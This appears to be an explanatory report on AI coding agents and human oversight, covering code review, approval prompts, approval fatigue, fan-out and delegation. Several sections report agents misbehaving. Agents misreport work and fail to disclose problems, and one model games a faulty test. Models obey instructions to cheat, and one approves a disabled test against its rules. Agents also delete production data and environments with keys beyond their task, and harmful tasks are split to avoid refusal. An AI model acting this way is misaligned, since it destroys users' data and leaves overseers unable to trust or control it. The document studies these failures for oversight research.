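Developers evidently didn't split the same work into more pull requests to meet the goal, since the median pull request nearly doubled in length and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points.

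Even after this growth, the median was well under the 200 lines that Smart Bear recommended as a limit for one review. Volume seems a better explanation for the thinner reviews. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

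If reviewers can read only a few changes carefully each month, a larger share of pull requests would get almost no careful attention when there are more and smaller ones. This is a reasonable reading of the numbers, but a reviewer may also read a change thoroughly and have nothing to add, and small changes should give them less to comment on.

At the firms in the Jellyfish data, reviews drew more comments after the firms adopted agents. Woodruff had argued that most teams respond to a large volume of code by approving it without much thought, but he withdrew the claim because of the November update, which he read the next day. The company that He and colleagues studied is clearly an unusual case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and a public target that rewarded merging. Near the end of the study, the company also began to approve some changes automatically.

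Agents may not be the reason reviews have become less thorough elsewhere. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in 103 projects that adopted agents with 228 developers in projects that hadn't. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. The developers who worked with agents also increased their testing slightly and wrote pull request descriptions 77% longer.

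### What reverts miss

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly. It should have risen if the company's thinner reviews had let through many more serious errors. He and colleagues also found that developers weren't significantly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature, within either one week or two.

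This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. Reverts are a poor way to count defects, because a developer reverts a change only after noticing a problem and deciding that undoing the change is better than repairing it. If PicoShare's new feature left the old download address open, nobody would revert it until someone found the leak. Even then, the owner would probably add the missing check and keep the feature.

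At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or with new ones in AI-written code, so the increase could be a good or a bad sign.

The share of changes that are reverted can also fall without any improvement in quality. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and reverts two. If it splits the same work into 200 smaller changes and still reverts two, the share falls from 2% to 1%, although just as many changes went wrong. A company that wants to know whether smaller deliveries are safer should therefore count serious defects per feature.

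Few companies seem to have the data for this. In the survey that Kerner describes, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach users. The Jellyfish data do include bug reports, and the November update found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. But bug reports, like reverts, depend on somebody finding the bug.

### Accepted code and correct code

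Many studies of agent-written pull requests measure whether projects accept them. He and colleagues cite earlier studies that found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but are accepted less often. Another study they cite found that developers later rewrite more of the agents' code. At He and colleagues' own company, AI-written pull requests were longer than others (a median of 66 lines versus 41) and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, but they merged about as often.

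That comparison adjusts for the size of each change because bigger changes get more attention from reviewers. This helps isolate the effect of AI authorship, but it also removes the effect of size, so the result can't show whether the same feature would get a better review in smaller pieces. Comparing small and large pull requests directly wouldn't show this either, because small changes are often easier work and maintainers may accept them more readily for that reason.

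Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written fixes for bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all of these fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. The projects had already merged all 47 human-written fixes, but the maintainers would now have accepted only 68% of them.

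After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's standards. In others, the fix didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the benchmark's tests hadn't caught the defect. The changes were small, since the human fixes in the sample averaged about 17 lines.

This result is more encouraging for human review than the laboratory experiment's, because expert reviewers noticed problems that the tests had missed. But METR didn't plant the defects, so nobody knows how many others the maintainers overlooked. The agents were also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might do considerably better. The tested agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would.

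Acceptance rates can mislead someone choosing a task size, because reviewers can accept incorrect work. If reviewers approve 95% of small changes and 80% of large ones, the small changes may be better, the reviewers may be checking them less closely, or both.

### The same change, whole and in parts

The best test would give some reviewers a whole change and others the same change in pieces, then count the planted defects each group finds. Di Biase and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2019 with changes written by people. Reviewers who got the change in pieces reported fewer false problems but didn't find more real ones. The experiment had only 28 developers, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

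A version for agents could use features like PicoShare's, at around 1,500 lines each. One group of reviewers would get the whole feature, and a second would get it as ten pull requests, with the same total time to review. A third would get the whole feature with a list of its ten parts. Comparing the groups would show whether dividing the work helps because people read less at once or only because they are told what to look for.

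The planted defects should be of two kinds. A reviewer who sees only one piece can find the first kind, such as a passphrase stored in readable form. The second kind is a missing change, such as an old download address that was never updated, and it may not belong to any of the ten pieces. Small deliveries could easily lead reviewers to catch more of the first kind and fewer of the second. If so, a single detection rate would hide both effects.

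Most of the pieces should be correct, as they would be in ordinary work. Otherwise reviewers would learn to expect a defect in every delivery, and the experiment couldn't show whether a run of good pieces makes them careless. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every defect.

The study would need more than 500 independent reviews, because telling a 40% detection rate from a 55% one takes about 170 in each group. The silent-defect experiment had 71 reviews in all. Reviewing 1,500 lines at the speed Smart Bear recommended takes almost four hours, so the reviews alone would take about 2,000 hours of programmers' time.

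## Whether approving plans and steps gives people control

By the time someone reviews a finished feature, the agent has already written the code and run its commands. A person can step in earlier by approving the agent's plan, approving its individual actions, or watching it work and interrupting. These checks also cover the agent's actions, which code review misses. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers have to check both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes while producing it. For example, PicoShare's new passphrase page could be flawless even if the agent deleted some uploaded files while testing it.

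| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A misunderstood goal or missing step, before any code exists | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | Time to understand the plan while the agent waits |
| Approving each action | A harmful command, before it runs | Whether the actions add up to the right result | A pause and a decision at every action |
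| Watching and interrupting | A wrong turn during the work | Harm that happens too fast to stop | Attention throughout the run |

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task's ordinary scope. Many products ask far more often. By default, Anthropic's coding agent asked users for approval before running commands or changing files, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

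### An experiment with plans and actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an AI agent as a daily assistant for six simulated tasks. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out one step at a time.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could not change the plan or the agent's actions. Another could add, delete, split or rewrite steps in the plan. A third had to check each action and could approve it, give feedback or choose a different one. The last group did both. The agent's original plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

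| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
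| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Overall, involving people made no significant difference to success. Editing the plan helped with the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step but could take only one action per step. Splitting that step would have fixed the problem, but few people managed to do this. On the alarm task, where the plan was already right, editing made results significantly worse.

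Checking the agent's actions helped with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have seen that error in the plan. Even when they could see the agent's choice, more than three-quarters of participants ended up with the wrong trip.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could change actions, 114 did so. Those who did both reported a heavier mental load.

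The researchers also asked whether people trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, about 50% of answers were calibrated in every group, the same score someone would get by trusting all six original plans. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed one. The plans looked plausible, and working on them didn't make people better at telling which were wrong.

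This measure is a bit harsh. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent still completed that task 78% of the time when working alone, so trusting the plan was fairly reasonable. The currency plan never worked, so trusting it was not reasonable.

The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, and a rigid plan format that people could easily break by accident. A current agent would probably handle a badly edited plan. Participants were also carrying out somebody else's instructions. PicoShare's owner knows what the feature is for and should be better at spotting a plan that wouldn't serve that purpose.

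### What people approve at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which seems likely because a plan gives them much more to judge than a single command does. But the two rates don't measure how well people catch errors. Most commands are safe, so approving 97% of them could be right, and a user may reject a workable plan because they have changed their mind.

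To measure errors directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier instead of the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

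The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than PicoShare's owner would. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. The comparison used only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Even with these limitations, 13.6% is a very poor result for a check meant to stop dangerous commands.

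One reason is that the prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that, across products, users tend to get the most useful information with plans and file edits, and the least with the single-command prompts that make up most approvals.

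Many people respond by turning off the prompts. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to approve almost any command.

### How habits change with experience

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

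Anthropic suggests that new users control the agent by approving each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something needs correcting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

This account is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who reach 750 sessions are probably keener on agents than those who stop after ten, so some of the difference may have existed from the start. Interruption rates and OpenAI's figures for tasks completed without intervention also don't measure whether stepping in improved the result.

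Other evidence suggests that people check less as they get used to an agent. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42% and inline comments per review fell by 22%. The pull requests weren't getting smaller, and reviewers of human-written changes in the same projects were becoming less likely to approve.

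Yu and colleagues think reviewers were approving out of habit, because people who had learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. That argument is weak, since reviewers also leave fewer comments on better code. Some reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would have improved the code. The study did not measure code quality directly, so we can't tell whether the reviewers' trust was deserved or complacent.

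A small experiment tried to separate trust from habit. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 participants, mostly engineering students, an AI's answers to questions about seven videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust and chose whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully. The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each task, even after adjusting for trust. This suggests that repetition alone can lead people to delegate more, although the study measured only what participants said they would do.

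### How people fall out of the loop

Engineers met this problem in factories and aircraft long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an operator who used to run a process by hand and now watches a machine run it, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Because the machine does the easy parts, the operator gets less practice but still has to handle the hardest situations.

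Part of the difficulty is that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making people record the readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The rest of the difficulty is that someone who takes over suddenly doesn't know what the process has been doing and has to decide with very little information. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

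Bainbridge also argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the person checking those decisions has "an impossible task". They can judge at most whether the results seem acceptable.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) cites a 1999 flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to flag, compared with 3% for people without the aid. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review three decades after Bainbridge's paper, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

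*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to follow a long stream of plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than they can read. The more they rely on the agent, the less they practise the skills needed to notice its mistakes. Developers then look for shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan.

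The paper also proposes a feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, oversimplified plans. This is a hypothesis, though research on models that flatter their users supports it. The evidence that skills decline is stronger for automation in general than for coding agents, where much of it comes from developers' own reports.

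Agents should be easier to supervise than the systems in Bainbridge's examples when they can be paused. Nobody can pause an aircraft in flight to work out what has gone wrong, but PicoShare's owner can stop an agent that is working on a separate copy of the code, read for half an hour and then decide what to do. The owner still has to notice that something is wrong, and stopping the agent won't restore files it has already deleted from the live site.

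### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The results from the 1,053 testers support the claim about approvals, but being in a position to intervene is effective only if people notice when they need to.

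*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that 69.2% of survey respondents interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. But some interviewees skipped or gave up on the agent's explanations of its reasoning because there was too much to read. One felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

An agent that stops when it is unsure can need less watching. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the AM-Bench results suggest that agents rarely ask about limits nobody has mentioned.

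*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which people and agents working together performed better than agents alone. People can contribute preferences and knowledge that the agent lacks, which is different from guessing whether a command is dangerous.

People want roughly this kind of shared work, according to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026). In its survey of 289 US adults, respondents often wanted an agent to do much of a task while a person stayed involved or kept the final say. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the final say is formal authority, and it gives real control only to someone who knows enough to use it.

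Approval is easiest to justify before an action that nobody can undo, because interrupting the agent afterwards would be too late. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would need about two or three approvals for every 300 actions, and a person might read that many requests. The 0.8% is an AI model's estimate across many kinds of work, and the approach depends on software reliably recognising irreversible actions.

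Anthropic's auto mode lets safe actions through, blocks risky ones and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged between May and June 2026, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also don't account for how often the system flagged each kind of session. If it flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, such harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic still advises people to review actions themselves when the agent is making high-stakes changes to live systems.

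### How many agents one person can tend

People who stop approving every action can supervise several agents at once. Research on robots offers a way to estimate how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time, *N*, as how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. The interaction effort, *I*, is roughly how long the person must spend on it before leaving it again. Each robot takes up *I*/(*N* + *I*) of the person's time, so the number that one person can tend, called fan-out, is

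(*N* + *I*)/*I*.

Suppose an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention. Its fan-out is 40/10, or four. A person supervising four such agents spends 10 minutes on each in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again, with no time left for anything else.

| Situation | Time alone | Attention needed | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 |
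| Remembering what each agent was doing takes 5 more minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 |
| Tasks and reviews are both twice as long | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 |
| The person skims the work | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 |

Larger tasks let a person run more agents only if the time needed to check each task grows more slowly than its size, for instance because automated tests do more of the checking.

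Olsen and Goodrich warn that the two times affect each other. Very precise instructions might let a robot work alone for longer, but writing them could take more time than it saves. Effort per robot also rises as a person adds robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. Most of this effort is thinking, which nobody can time directly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how long robots stay active and how many a person can keep working, then use the equation to calculate the effort.

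The formula predicts how many agents a person can keep busy better than it predicts how many they can oversee. A robot can look effective while it heads quickly towards its target and into a dead end, and an agent can look just as effective when its work contains a silent defect. Skimming raises fan-out from four to seven, but the person catches fewer errors. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most silent defects even when they supervised only one agent.

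### What would show that a checkpoint works

To learn whether a checkpoint changes outcomes, researchers would have to run agents on the same tasks, randomly assign which runs include the checkpoint, and compare the finished work. They can't learn this by counting approvals, rejections or interruptions.

A test of plan approval would compare three groups of runs. In the first, there would be no checkpoint. In the second, a person would approve or revise the agent's plan. In the third, the agent would reconsider its own plan with no human input. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the person's involvement or simply from reviewing the plan again.

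Some of the plans should contain planted errors, such as leaving out PicoShare's old download address. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such "canaries" for testing whether reviewers are still paying attention. Other plans should be correct, since people in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju often made correct plans worse. The researchers would record whether the finished feature protects every file, how long the person spent, and how often the person objected to something that was fine.

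Planting errors also keeps the study to a manageable size. Showing that a checkpoint raises success on flawed plans from 50% to 65% takes about 170 runs per group, while showing that it halves a rare harm, from 2% of sessions to 1%, takes about 2,300. But Bainbridge warns against making a system fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator will stop trusting the system. A company that plants errors in everyday work would therefore have to do it sparingly.

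To study interruptions, Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people hand over, check afterwards and take back. Software allows a more direct test. Whenever a user interrupts an agent in an isolated environment, the system could copy the agent and its files and let the copy continue without the interruption. If the interrupted runs produce better features than their copies, the interruptions helped. If the copies do just as well, people are interrupting at the wrong moments or correcting things the agent would have fixed anyway.

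## How broad instructions change what agents do

An agent can finish a task correctly and still do something along the way that nobody wanted. It might build PicoShare's passphrase page but also redesign the home page, run up a large bill, or report tests it never ran. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints about such behavior.

### What users complain about

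The researchers started with 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI classifier found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of the posts. It counted only problems with how an agent went about its work, and excluded complaints that an agent couldn't do something, such as fix a bug. The researchers sorted the failures into seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Typical complaint | Would a narrower task help? |
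|---|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without progress, costs too much or stops early | Often |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from the agreed plan | Sometimes |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports work it didn't do | Rarely |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It does extra work, or something risky, without asking | Sometimes |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It sounds too certain or flatters the user | Rarely |
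| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals private data | Rarely |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes the check but misses the point | Rarely |

The last column is a judgment based on the descriptions, because the study didn't compare tasks of different sizes. A narrower task should help most with the first group. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times, and a small task with a time limit would have cut that short. A narrower task should also make extra work easier to spot, since a change to the home page looks out of place when the request was about the database. But the owner still has to state the limits, because agents often break unstated ones.

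Misrepresentation happens on very small tasks too. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks that involved reading or downloading a file, and arranged for something to go wrong. On one task, the most honest model, GPT-4.1, failed to report the problem 27.5% of the time, and the least honest, Kimi K2, failed to report it 97.5% of the time.

Newer models differ just as widely in whether they game a check. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 tries, and pointed out the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120 tries, and clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of those. It had never chosen the shortcut when asked about similar choices in 200 written dilemmas, so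 asking models how they would behave is a poor way to choose between them.

### How often these failures happen

The Reddit shares don't show how common each failure is. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and they can't post about a failure they never noticed. The classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures human readers found.

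Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five of the 23 specific failures in the seven groups, and 14 to 17 people rated each failure. How many users had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. For example, excessive flattery and apology accounted for only 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 users asked about this failure had experienced it.

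Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated bypassing a security control as especially serious, and only five of 17 said an agent had done this to them. Such bypasses may be rare, or people may usually miss them.

Survey respondents who had experienced a failure considered it less serious than those who hadn't, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned how to deal with it. But the survey recruited frequent users, so anyone who gave up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part.

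The long-term remedy participants proposed most often was changing the agent's instructions. This is a little discouraging, since ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common of the 23 failures on Reddit, at 13%.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of all failures, while the share of termination and resource failures grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so people gave them larger tasks with more room for waste. That is plausible, but every other group's share would also rise if adherence failures became rarer and nothing else changed.

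### How a vague goal gives people moral cover

Broad instructions can also affect the behaviour of the person who gives them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten rolls and, for each one, earned the number they reported in cents. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a 6 every time earned 60.

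Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reported each roll | About 95% |
| The program followed a rule the participant wrote for each number | About 75% |
| The program learned from example data the participant chose | About 50% |
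| The program followed a goal the participant set on a dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly identical results.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral cost of cheating, which is partly the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Writing the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" means spelling out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out the lie and can tell themselves they never asked for one. One of their real-world examples is rent-pricing software that was sold on its ability to find every opportunity to raise prices and that engaged in unlawful price fixing.

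The 15% figure probably understates honesty, because only people who chose the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Anyone who picked the middle setting out of habit counted as a partial cheat. But the scoring can't explain the result for example data, where there was no dial and one of the three choices was plainly honest. The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, since the researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

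The effect also seems to depend on how people give their instructions. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they said they had asked for cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Outside raters put the share at 40%, still far below the roughly 85% of people who cheated with the dial. People usually instruct coding agents in writing, so the dial results may overstate the risk for them. The risk is probably greater when a company tells an agent to increase a number and never asks how it did so.

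### Whether the agent refuses

The programs in the first two experiments simply followed their settings. Köbis and colleagues then gave people's written instructions to human agents and to four language models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They used the die game and a second task, in which people reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax on them to the Red Cross. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by obeying. The models followed about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die game.

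A flat ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's request, reduced cheating more than a reminder that dishonesty is wrong. This is another reason to state limits explicitly, though a person who wants the agent to cheat won't do so.

These models are now old, and newer tests give mixed results. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive ordered a company's AI agent to help cover up fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused in all ten runs, while DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once and GLM 4.7 never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also consistently refused, although it had carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully in the die game. Models may well refuse to help with serious crimes but go along with minor dishonesty, so how a model responds to one is weak evidence of how it will respond to the other.

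*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested more recent models. The leading models passed at least 93% of the tests that checked whether they resisted unsafe pressure from a teammate and reported misconduct. Open-weight models resisted the pressure in 75% of tests. When the leading models failed, it was mostly because they decided for themselves that breaking a rule would do no harm. In one coding task, a teammate switched off a faulty test and asked Claude Opus to approve the change. Claude Opus approved it three times, although its instructions banned any change to the tests.

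### Consistent and erratic mistakes

Long, open-ended work may also make an agent's mistakes less predictable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt each task at least 30 times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is large when a model makes the same mistake every time, and variance is large when its results differ from run to run. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

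For code, they score each test as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes a test with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). In the earlier example of two agents that each averaged 50% on ten tasks, the agent that always failed the same five has an error-incoherence of 0, and the agent that succeeded half the time on each task has an error-incoherence of 0.5.

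The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software bugs and other tasks. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were erratic. Because harder tasks take longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs at the same task. The longer runs succeeded about as often, but their errors were noticeably more erratic.

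Erratic and consistent mistakes need different checks. If PicoShare's owner had an agent build the feature five times, a mistake in only one version would stand out, but if the agent always overlooked the old download address, all five versions would have the same mistake. In a test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance but left the bias unchanged. Repeating the work is also much harder once an agent has changed something in the real world.

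The main criticism is that the measure doesn't capture what people normally mean by incoherence. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with almost no error could still score as highly incoherent. For a single test, dividing the variance by the error gives exactly the pass rate, *p*, so an agent that passes 99% of the time scores 0.99 for incoherence and one that never passes scores 0. In a reply, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

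That flaw probably doesn't explain the result for longer runs, since they succeeded about as often as the shorter ones. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, whichever model is answering. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

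It is also unclear whether long runs cause the erratic errors or are just a sign that the agent is struggling. When the researchers gave models more room to reason on the science questions, the share of errors that were erratic fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The study is therefore decent evidence that an unusually long run deserves a closer look, but weak evidence that dividing a task would make the agent's errors more consistent.

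### A small task with wide access

A task describes what a person wants done, while permissions limit what the agent can do. PicoShare's owner could ask an agent to correct a spelling mistake while leaving the live database's password where the agent can find it. Or the owner could delegate the whole passphrase feature but restrict the agent to a copy of the site with no real files. The second task is much larger, but the agent could do much less damage.

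In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database while using the coding agent Cursor, with Claude Opus 4.6, for a small task. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, then searched the code for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file.

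PocketOS had created that key to add and remove web domains. The news aggregator Bubbles reports that the key could also delete live data, and that Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds. It also erased the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the live data, so PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the lost data from its disaster backups and added a delay to deletions, according to Particle News' *claude powered agent wipes pocketos production database and backups*.

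Most of the public details come from Crane, who blames both Cursor and Railway. Railway's changes, however, suggest Crane's account of the missing safeguards is right. Making the task smaller would hardly have helped, since it was already routine. A key that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a December 2025 case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working in. Amazon called this user error because the employee had broader permissions than expected. According to TechTarget, Amazon also disputed parts of the reporting and said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. If the reports are right, both explanations are partly true, since the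 permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out.

In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions, while people who had experienced one leaned towards rewriting the instructions or checking the work more. Changing permissions is probably the better response to an action as fast and destructive as the one at PocketOS.

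### When an agent sees only a fragment

Narrow tasks also carry a risk, because an agent that sees only part of a job may not notice that the whole job is going wrong. Suppose PicoShare's owner is moving everyone's files to a new disk, and asks one agent to copy them and another to delete the old folder. If the copying fails halfway, the second agent's task still looks reasonable. A single agent handling the whole move would be more likely to notice that files were missing from the new disk.

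Someone could also deliberately divide a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary, so that no agent would see enough to object. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that commercial agents operating phones sometimes recognised openly malicious tasks but rarely reacted when an ordinary-looking action hid the harm. Agents were more likely to refuse at some point during a full task than at its first step. Later steps may have revealed more about the purpose, but a longer task also gives an agent more chances to refuse.

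An honest owner can reduce the first risk by including the purpose with each piece, as people who favour handing over whole goals recommend. The agent deleting the old folder would then have a reason to check the new disk first. A dishonest owner can still leave the purpose out or lie about it. Detecting that would require reviewing the requests together, which is difficult if they go to different companies' agents.

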